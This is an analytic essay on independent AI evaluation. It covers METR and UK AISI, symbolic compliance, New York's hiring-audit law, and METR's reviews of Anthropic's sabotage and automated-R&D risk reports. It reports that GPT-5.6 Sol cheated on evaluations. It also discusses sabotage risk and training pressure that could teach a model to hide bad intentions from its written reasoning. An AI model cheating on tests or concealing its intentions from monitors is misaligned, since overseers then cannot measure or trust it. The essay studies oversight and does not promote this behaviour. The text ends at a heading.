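Some disagreements are about what evaluators are for. METR and government institutes have concentrated on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Kalkar and colleagues want independent verifiers to cover everyday harms as well, by testing AI where people use it.

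Kalkar and colleagues' strongest argument is that many of the people who need evidence about AI can't get it from tests of a model alone. They cite a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. A school or hospital needs to know what happens when its own staff use a system over several months, and often nobody collects this information. The way a system fits into people's work can also cause harm. A model may summarise medical notes accurately in a test but still harm patients if it leads busy doctors to stop reading the originals. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine reliability, accessibility, effects on jobs and services, and who gains and who loses. They describe a proposal for people with disabilities to test AI tools in homes and workplaces.

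They also argue that the choice is urgent because governments are now deciding what evaluators will do, and if laws, training and methods develop around catastrophic risk, it will be expensive to add everything else later. The 91 per cent figure, though, shows how widely organisations use AI, not how much harm results. Kalkar and colleagues accept that methods for testing AI in use still need refinement and validation. Two of them run a project that develops such methods, so they have an interest in demand for this work.

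The case for putting catastrophic risks first starts with their scale. UK AISI explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it generally chose the risks with the greatest potential for harm. It also favoured areas where government had special expertise, such as national security, and where it wouldn't duplicate other people's work. It did study some wider effects on society, including psychological ones.

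The argument is stronger still because people learn about the two kinds of harm differently. Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice kills 1,000 people a year, while another system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million. Both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Doctors, courts and journalists may notice the bad advice, and the company can then correct it. Nobody can undo the disaster, and there may be no sign of it until it happens. Evaluators with access to unreleased models are among the few outsiders who could give a warning.

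But the 0.1 per cent in this example is an assumption, and real estimates of catastrophic risk are very uncertain. If the true chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be one death a year, and evaluators would save far more lives by working on medical advice. Courts and journalists also can't always deal with everyday harms by themselves, because they often lack the internal information that would show what went wrong.

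How much effort each kind of work deserves therefore depends on how likely catastrophes are and how well other institutions handle ordinary harms. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers choose which AI systems need independent evaluation, based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be and how vulnerable the affected people are. They also cite a survey whose respondents found independent verifiers most useful where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse". That supports checking for catastrophes at least as much as checking an AI system that decides who gets welfare benefits.

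A single evaluator would find it hard to settle this by doing a bit of both. ESSEC Knowledge's *Dealing With Conflicting Institutional Demands* explains that organisations can often compromise when people disagree about methods, but that disagreements over goals are more serious because they concern an organisation's reason to exist. METR could fairly easily reformat its reports to suit hospitals. But if it moved half its staff from AI research risks to hospital software, it would become a different organisation, and donors and researchers who value its current work might leave.

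### How evaluators limit expectations

Evaluators can also try to lower audiences' expectations. After METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, some people took it for an auditor of AI labs. METR replied that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that didn't provide meaningful oversight.

One reason METR gave was that it had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. Nobody formally expected its results to influence release decisions, and its access was too limited for a proper evaluation. For GPT-4, METR's team couldn't train the model further and never had the final version. METR said its main aim was to develop the science of evaluation so that governments, labs or other evaluators could use its methods.

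UK AISI was similarly modest when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, before February 2025. It thought the science was too new for independent evaluations to certify a system, by which it meant giving confident assurances that the system was safe. But it also said outside evaluations would often have legitimacy because the evaluators were independent and free of conflicts of interest.

METR now does much more than in those early pilots, but in June 2026 it still didn't claim to provide formal oversight. In a footnote to its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the evaluation only for confidential information. METR said it hadn't changed its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers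 not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

That reason doesn't apply to METR's work inside Anthropic, because Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but METR still lacks the powers of a formal overseer there.

UK AISI has left its statement about certification on its website, with a note about the new name. This suggests it still doesn't claim to certify models as safe, though an old page is weak evidence of its current view. It also has no power to block a release, so a certificate from it would still be advice, even if it sounded more authoritative.

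Disclaimers like these protect an evaluator from blame for promises it never made, and they help careful readers. But an evaluator can't control how other people describe its work. Brundage and colleagues count a later METR review as an audit at their lowest level of assurance, and a company that wants credit for outside scrutiny has little reason to repeat the disclaimer. A disclaimer also doesn't help an audience that needs an audit. A regulator that must decide whether a lab broke the law would still have to find an auditor.

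### Separate reports for separate audiences

Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different audiences different versions of an evaluation. The company and the body that supervises evaluators would receive everything, as would a regulator or court if the company had to fix something. Insurers and companies that use a model would get the findings relevant to their decisions. Legislators and standards bodies would see anonymized patterns from many evaluations. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations.

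For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could have given each audience information it could use, instead of fitting everything into one post. It could have sent the regulator the records of the cheating and the calculations behind all three estimates. It could have given business customers examples of the shortcuts the model took in software tasks, and told the public that the model cheated too often for METR to measure its abilities reliably.

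This works when audiences need different amounts of detail, but it doesn't help an investor who wants a reliable number when none exists. Kalkar and colleagues don't include investors among their recipients, so most investors would presumably get only the public statement.

Separate reports also create a risk that an evaluator will give the lab a reassuring summary and the regulator a worrying one. Each might look fair to a reader who saw only that version. Black describes how organisations give accounts of themselves to satisfy different audiences, and how those accounts can drift from what the organisations do. Evaluators could guard against this by stating the same overall conclusion and main limitations in every version. If METR tells a regulator that a measurement isn't robust, it should tell customers too. The supervising body, which would hold the full record, could compare the versions.

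### Separate organisations for separate functions

The other remedy is to divide the work among several organisations. Kalkar and colleagues want legislators to decide which risks need evaluation, standards bodies to set the methods, and evaluators to carry out the tests. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would then decide what to do about the findings, which Kalkar and colleagues call "evidence, not verdicts". Other bodies would license the evaluators and settle disputes.

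For example, an evaluator with expertise in both AI and education would test an AI tutor built on a frontier model. The developer, the company selling the tutor, schools, teachers and parents would each receive findings at a suitable level of detail, then make their own decisions. A licence to evaluate AI tutors wouldn't entitle the same organisation to assess a model's hacking ability.

This arrangement would have made METR's task in June easier. A standards body could have decided beforehand how to count cheating, and a regulator could have decided what should happen after an unreliable result. METR would only have had to run the tests and report the results. Specialisation would also let METR keep working on catastrophic risks while other evaluators studied AI in schools and hospitals.

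Many of the necessary bodies don't yet exist, and dividing the work creates new problems. One is that when several organisations share a task, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for a failure, which Black calls the problem of "many hands". Suppose a standards body decides that cheating counts as failure, an evaluator applies the rule correctly, and a regulator then approves a model that turns out to be dangerous. The evaluator can blame the rule, the standards body can say it never approved the model, and the regulator can say it relied on the experts. The law would need to state in advance who must act when a test gives an unreliable result.

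The organisations would also still depend on each other, just as the Financial Action Task Force depended on other organisations when it gave up its blacklists. A standards body that needs labs to adopt its methods may make those methods less strict, and an evaluator that needs a licence may avoid criticising the body that grants it.

Separation doesn't settle how to divide money and skilled people between catastrophic risks and everyday harms. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers define which risks evaluators cover. That would give the choice some of the democratic authority that Rost finds missing from the labs' voluntary commitments. It would also give labs and evaluators a strong reason to lobby, and the labs can afford to lobby much more.

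## How can real scrutiny be told from compliance for show?

A lab can win acceptance through substantive compliance, which means changing how it works so that a safety requirement serves its purpose. It can also win acceptance through symbolic compliance, by setting up the policies, committees and outside reviews that its audiences expect without changing its practices to match. In either case, the lab can announce that independent experts have tested its model, and most people who read the announcement will never see the tests.

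### How policy and practice come apart

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of compliance for show in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations set up formal structures, such as policies and departments, partly because other people expect a proper organisation to have them. When a structure gets in the way of daily work, the organisation can keep it for appearances while staff carry on as before. Sociologists call this gap between formal policy and practice "decoupling".

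Compliance can be for show without anyone planning to deceive. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) point out in *Minimum Viable Ethics* that even insiders may believe a structure works if the company is divided into separate units and nobody tracks results.

Lauren Edelman extended the idea to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). US civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many employers created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which showed good faith whether or not they changed who got hired. As these measures spread, people came to see them as compliance, so employers had helped define the law that applied to them.

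AI labs have had a similar influence. Several labs published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk before any law required them to. Illinois legislators had good reason to build on this practice, but as a result a lab's own framework has become the standard for judging it.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, the kind Meyer and Rowan described, an organisation has a policy but doesn't follow it. For example, a lab might promise outside testing of every major new model, but call its next model a minor update and skip the testing when a rival is about to launch a product. An auditor could expose this by comparing the policy with the lab's internal test results.

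In means-ends decoupling, an organisation follows its policy faithfully, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example, because the model cheated too often for METR to get a robust measurement. If a law had required only that an outsider run this test, OpenAI would have complied fully. A less careful evaluator than METR could have published the standard figure without a warning.

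In means-ends decoupling, an organisation follows its policies, but the policies do little to achieve their purpose. Bromley and Powell thought this was becoming more common because outside monitoring makes it harder for organisations to ignore their policies outright. An auditor who checks only whether a lab followed its procedures will miss the problem.

Interviews provide some evidence of decoupling inside technology companies. Ahlawat and colleagues spoke to 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics in industry or had done so in the previous three years. They had often established review processes, documentation and reusable tools, but the researchers found "significant decoupling" between these practices and changes to products. Ethics staff had no authority over products, depended on support from senior leaders, and had different priorities from product teams, including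 on release dates. They made more progress when they presented their work as preparation for regulation or as quality control.

The interviews give only the ethics staff's side and can't show how often products changed. But outside evaluators probably face the same obstacles, because they have less authority over a lab's products than its employees do.

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, gives examples of structures that look like control without providing it, such as an advisory committee with no veto. He also suggests that more regulation could leave companies with less control over their AI, because it spreads authority across too many departments. He doesn't test this, and some rules would have the opposite effect, such as one naming a single executive who must approve each release. His committee example still applies to evaluations. If an evaluator's report goes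 only to people who can't delay a release, the lab can say it has a process for dealing with bad news even though nobody in that process can act on it.

### When substance pays

Symbolic compliance is usually cheaper. A lab that cares only about money gains from substantive compliance only if:

**extra cost of substantive compliance < chance that an audience detects the difference × loss if it does**

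In a hypothetical example, a token evaluation costs a lab $1 million and a thorough one costs $21 million, including sales lost while the release waits. If customers and regulators found out that the evaluation was only for show, the lab would lose $200 million in contracts and fines. The expected loss equals the $20 million saved by the token evaluation when the chance of detection is 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is $10 million and the token evaluation is cheaper, while at 15 per cent it is $30 million and the thorough one is cheaper.

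At a 5 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed $400 million to have the same effect. If the evaluator could start earlier and avoid most of the delay, the extra cost might fall to $8 million, and the thorough evaluation would then pay even at 5 per cent.

The inequality leaves out the direct benefits of finding faults. If a thorough evaluation prevented accidents that would have cost the lab $25 million on average, the lab should want one even if nobody was watching. Some managers also care about safety for its own sake. The inequality matters most for rare catastrophes, where much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

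It also assumes that audiences never wrongly accuse a lab whose evaluations are thorough. Suppose they catch 15 per cent of token evaluations but also condemn 10 per cent of thorough ones. Being thorough then reduces the lab's risk of being condemned by only five percentage points, which is worth $10 million and no longer covers the $20 million cost. People who dismiss every evaluation as public relations therefore weaken labs' incentive to be thorough, as do people who believe every evaluation.

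*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, July 2026) presents a fuller mathematical model, in which a vendor sells an AI system to a business customer. The vendor chooses how open to be to inspection and how much to do to reduce harm. The customer buys only if the vendor reaches a minimum level of openness, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can penalise the vendor for harm, but only if there is evidence.

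The vendor in the model reaches the minimum level of openness and stops there, because more openness would cost money and make penalties more likely. It then reduces harm according to this rule, up to the point where no harm is left:

**harm reduction = (size of penalty ÷ cost of reducing harm) × (ordinary exposure + exposure through independent audits)**

A vendor's faults normally come to light through its own openness and its customers' monitoring. When these reveal little and nobody audits the vendor, it satisfies the visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance. It gets worse when customers can't easily switch suppliers, because evidence of a fault is then less useful to them and they look for less of it.

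In their worked example, the system has a 60 per cent chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing:

| Setting | Reduction in the chance of harm | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch supplier, no independent audit | 23 percentage points | 37% |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 33 percentage points | 27% |
| Easier to switch, strong independent audit | 60 percentage points | 0% |

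These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for real companies. In the example, the audit accounts for most of the reduction in harm. An audit less than half as strong as the one in the last row would remove all the harm, even if switching remained hard.

In both the model and the simple inequality, penalties, detection and cost determine what a company does. The main difference is that the vendor in the model can keep the chance of detection low by refusing to be more open, whereas the inequality treats that chance as fixed. The model fits AI labs better because they decide how much evaluators see. It also suggests a way around this problem, which is to make companies pay for harm whenever it happens, so that they have a reason to prevent it even when inspectors have little evidence about their precautions.

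Burnat and Davidson leave out competition between vendors and how reputations build over time, which may matter a lot to a company that sells itself as trustworthy. They also warn that an audit can itself be symbolic, in which case it adds little to the chance of detection. Their model therefore shows what a real audit could achieve, but not how to tell it from a symbolic one.

### The White House commitments of 2023

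Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure companies' compliance from the outside. Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examines eight commitments that 15 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. These included outside testing, public reporting, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

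The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 75.6 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They used only information the companies had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only 17 per cent fits the individual company scores they report.

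A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences against theft.

A high score can be misleading too. The best average was 92.2 per cent, for helping people identify AI-generated audio and images. But half the companies didn't develop models that produce either, so they could get full marks without doing anything. The researchers also gave a company credit for constructive steps even when its other actions undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

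The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. The members may have done more about safety. But the Forum has published technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so its members may also be better at producing evidence that earns points. That would fit Edelman's argument that companies help define what compliance looks like.

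The study doesn't compare companies' behaviour before and after the commitments, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making such commitments, companies publish what they have done about each one.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has gone further and made some AI audits compulsory. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. Each year, these employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by sex and race. They must also publish the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool.

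In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents for the paper *Null Compliance*. Acting as job seekers, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes. Eighteen employers had published an audit report and 13 had published a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 had published a notice.

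These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool's output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion that people reached in another way. If two employers use the same software to score applicants, the one that gives the score more weight than anything else must have an audit, but the one that gives more weight to the interview doesn't need one. An outsider who finds no report on either website can't tell which employer needed an audit.

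Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An employer with no published report might also use no such tool, or have posted the report somewhere hard to find. It might never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have kept a completed audit to itself. Only some of these explanations would be breaches, so although outsiders can confirm compliance when they see it, they can't confirm a breach from a missing report. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

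The reports that employers did publish were suspiciously favourable. American employers often use a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most-selected group's. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.7, which could attract regulators' or lawyers' attention. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8.

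The tools may really have been that fair, but in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the 80 per cent rule. Several audit firms said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

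An employer might find it cheaper to withhold a bad report than to publish it, particularly if it doesn't expect the city to notice. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so a bad result doesn't breach the law, but it could be evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the fine for not publishing. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year.

The city was unlikely to notice. New York State's Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's enforcement agency found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the agency. The agency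 has agreed to make most of the Comptroller's recommended changes.

Even a complete and honest audit may not help the people it is for. The students searched an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit report, often without success. None of the 13 different reports explained its results well enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. If the audits were meant to help candidates make informed choices, this is means-ends decoupling.

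More reports have appeared since then. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116, all those they knew of up to early November 2024, but still described extensive difficulty identifying them. The content of an audit also depends heavily on the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules don't settle how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. They also don't settle whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision. An audit of the software alone could pass a fair scoring tool even if managers used its scores unfairly.

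Illinois's law on AI labs avoids some of these problems. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue usually make it clear which labs need an audit, and the attorney general would notice if a lab's report didn't arrive. But New York's experience suggests that officials may file away a weak report without reading it carefully, unless somebody has the time and skill to check the auditor's work.

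### Do evaluations mainly help the labs?

Some critics think outside evaluation does more harm than good, even when the evaluators are sincere. The fullest version of this argument is *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI.

Apollo Research's published plan for reducing risk through evaluations assumed that regulations would require independent audits, and action after a worrying result. The essay objects that no such regulations existed, so a lab could carry on whatever an evaluator found. Meanwhile, evaluation attracted money and talented people who could have campaigned for those regulations.

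Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree about how likely this is. The essay concludes that companies should bear the burden of proof and have to show that their work is safe before they continue. Evaluators instead let companies continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. Passing their tests doesn't show that a model is safe, as UK AISI accepts.

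The labs, meanwhile, get free testing and good publicity and give up almost nothing. The essay adds that evaluators depend on labs for access and move in the same social circles, and that outsiders take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent. One reader replied that a politician who knows little about AI may relax if an evaluator tells them a model can't yet cause a catastrophe, and may later regret it.

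Other readers disagreed. One pointed out that the EU has its AI Act and that California and New York have AI laws too, and claimed that evaluators' work had helped to get them passed. The essay's claim about regulations is weaker now that Illinois requires audits, and it was always too strong for the EU, where the Commission has powers over models. But the essay is right that Illinois still doesn't require a lab to delay or change a model after a bad audit.

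Several readers argued that evaluators have to come before strong laws, because legislators are more willing to require tests that somebody already knows how to run. One reader noted that the burden of proof falls on people who want new regulation anyway, since they have to persuade legislators of the danger. The same reader compared AI with medicines, which the United States regulated more strictly in stages. Drug companies didn't have to prove that their products worked until 1962, when a public outcry led to a stronger law. This history offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks the first serious AI accident could be so catastrophic that there would be no chance to pass stronger laws afterward.

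Evaluators can also put the burden of proof on the labs. When METR reviews a lab's risk report, the lab has to make the case that its model is acceptably safe. This is closer to the essay's standard than a test that a model passes by default. But if METR is unconvinced, the lab still decides whether to release the model.

The essay doesn't show that evaluation has reduced support for regulation. Without METR, its donors might have funded campaigners, but they might also have funded an unrelated cause. The essay's argument about publicity is stronger. If a lab can take credit for a favourable evaluation and block an unfavourable one, the evaluation helps it look careful without making carelessness any riskier. The answer is to agree terms that let the evaluator publish unfavourable results, which makes symbolic compliance riskier for the lab.

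### Producing facts and assessing evidence

When outsiders are said to have "evaluated" a model, they may have produced facts, for example by testing whether the model can break into a network, or they may have assessed what the available evidence implies about risk. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and draws this distinction, puts METR's and UK AISI's tests for dangerous capabilities in the first category and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report in the second. METR's report on rogue deployments at four labs did both.

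Suppose a tester reports that a model completed 300 of 1,000 hacking tasks. Another team could check this by rerunning the tasks. Whether the lab should release the model also depends on how hard the tasks were, how well the safeguards work and who will have access. A lab could truthfully advertise independent testing even if nobody outside the company had considered those questions. It could also hire an excellent reviewer to consider them but give the reviewer only the facts that supported a release.

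Shlegeris thinks the two jobs need different skills, and doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both. He expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the evidence that matters when AI becomes most dangerous, and labs to report the rest. If so, reviewers will have to be good at noticing what a lab has left out and deciding which of its claims need checking.

Assessors will also have to decide how to treat missing evidence. Shlegeris describes how AI Lab Watch, a project that rated labs on safety, gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little about its security. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible. Giving a poor rating for missing evidence encourages labs to disclose more, but the rating no longer represents the assessor's best guess about the lab's actual security. An assessor can avoid some of this confusion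 by giving that best guess and reporting separately how much of the necessary evidence the lab provided.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders rarely see enough to judge an evaluation directly, but they can often find out about the conditions in which it took place. It is especially useful to know who set the scope, whether the evaluator could publish an adverse result, whether a finding could delay a release, and whether anyone rechecked the fixes.

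Labs and evaluators usually negotiate the scope of an evaluation, so a scope proposed by the lab isn't necessarily a bad sign. It is a worse sign if the lab refused to let the evaluator examine something important, or if the scope left out the systems most likely to cause trouble, such as a powerful model that only the lab's staff use. A good report lists what the evaluator asked for and didn't get. If a report doesn't explain how the scope was chosen, readers should assume that the lab chose it.

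The right to publish an adverse result matters most when both sides agree on it before the tests begin, because afterwards the lab knows what it would be suppressing. The terms that labs and evaluators signed in autumn 2026 differ a great deal on this point. Where the terms are secret, readers can look at the evaluator's record. If about 30 per cent of thorough evaluations should find a serious problem, an evaluator that published everything would have less than a 3 per cent chance of producing ten favourable reports in a row (0.7 to the power of 10). Ten such reports would suggest that the evaluator's tests were too easy, that the lab had chosen which results to release, or that its models were unusually safe. Nobody knows the true percentage for AI models, so such a record would justify asking questions but would not prove bias.

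The dates of an evaluation are the first thing to check when judging whether a finding could delay a release. For example, SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, which left OpenAI little time to fix anything serious before the release. An evaluation that ends after the release can still lead to later changes, but it can't inform the decision to release. The lab's policy should also say who receives a serious finding and whether that person can stop the release.

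If a lab has never delayed a model, its evaluators may have found no serious problems. If evaluators reported serious problems in three models and the lab released all three on schedule without explaining what it had fixed, that would be much stronger evidence that the evaluations were for show.

Someone other than the lab should check that a fix works. Suppose an evaluator finds 20 prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and the lab announces that it has blocked them all. The lab may have repaired the underlying weakness, or it may have taught the model to refuse only those 20 prompts. The evaluator can find out by testing the original prompts again, along with 20 new ones of the same kind. If the original prompts now fail but 15 of the new ones work, the lab has fixed the reported examples and left most of the problem in place.

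## Does outside evaluation change what labs do?

An outside evaluation can lead a lab to correct a claim, repair a safeguard, change its decision about releasing a model, or change its routine practices. Corrected claims are the easiest to trace, because METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports along with accounts of what changed between drafts. Labs usually announce the other changes themselves, so outsiders often can't tell whether a change happened or whether an evaluator contributed to it.

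### The 2025 pilot

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It defines "sabotage risk" as the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concludes that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. The report describes the exercise as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later create. An internal team and METR each reviewed it.

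METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. If it had, the model might have learned to leave them out, and their absence would be weaker evidence that it had none. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR then asked for details, and Anthropic looked again and found that it might not have been. Anthropic revised parts of its sabotage risk report as a result.

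This is the clearest case of an evaluator causing a correction, because Anthropic had already given a different answer and checked it only when METR asked. METR also read the revised text, so someone outside the company confirmed the change.

METR had other effects on Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so at least 12 of the original 23 no longer appeared. METR says Anthropic's published report addressed many of the original issues.

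METR followed a similar process in March 2026 for Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision.

### The May 2026 review

METR's most critical review was of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

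Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1 per cent. Even if all 16 had chosen that answer, the survey couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

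Five of the 16 employees initially chose answers that implied more risk. Anthropic sent them follow-up messages, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that questioning only these five could bias the result, since they might feel pressure to give a more reassuring answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

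Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person had clearly answered a different question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

METR had further doubts about the survey because its title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a threshold in its safety policy, and one table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR's randomised trials on AI and programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

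The argument based on the survey also had two gaps. First, Anthropic tried to show that the model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed research up dramatically without full automation. For example, people might still choose the direction of the research while AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment. Second, Anthropic assumed that AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an argument for it.

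METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it automating a risky field of science. But that evidence from public use came after the release, so it could not have justified Anthropic's decision to release the model.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that took into account two changes it expected Anthropic to make. The first was to state that one respondent had never directly answered the question. The second was to add the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements, to match the question staff had seen.

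These changes resolved one significant and one minor issue, leaving four significant and three minor ones, including the choice of answers, the sample of 16 and both gaps in the argument. METR's verdict was the same in both reviews. Anthropic had agreed to describe its evidence more accurately, but that evidence still didn't support the conclusion.

METR promised a further review if the public text differed in ways that affected its opinions. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, lists no such review by early November, which is indirect evidence that Anthropic made the expected changes.

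Anthropic may have taken more of METR's advice in its next report. METR had recommended using evidence that would reveal faster progress before finished models do, and in August Anthropic cited such "leading indicators". But Anthropic was already monitoring the pace of improvement in February, so METR may only have encouraged a change that was under way.

### What METR could not detect

METR has been fairly specific about the limits of these reviews. In the pilot, it wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to find out whether the company had misrepresented anything, but it managed to interview only one. That person's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but one interview would probably not have exposed a false answer about work the person didn't know well. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing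 had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

In the May review, METR did not investigate in depth whether AI research was a good early warning for other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report. METR could find weak reasoning and contradictions in what Anthropic showed it, but it depended on the company for most of the underlying facts.

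### The November 2026 reviews

METR reviewed the August risk report's section on misalignment in October and returned to the topic of automated research on 5 November. By then the dispute was about the pace of progress. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI doubling that pace, so that the company achieves in one year what would otherwise take two.

Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double, which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean a factor of 1.3. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

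In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Not all METR staff read the evidence the same way. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it in July. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had passed the threshold by the time the report came out.

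That report was METR's companion analysis of Anthropic's pace of development, which estimated that the pace had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

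On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about the July models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages at the time.

Despite the suggestive timing, it is unclear whether METR deserves the credit. Anthropic had warned on 2 November, before METR published, that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. It may have been reacting to METR's findings even then, since METR had been examining its data since August. In an account published by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish instead said that Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to speed up. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons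 to keep its prospectus accurate.

### A reported repair to GPT-5.5

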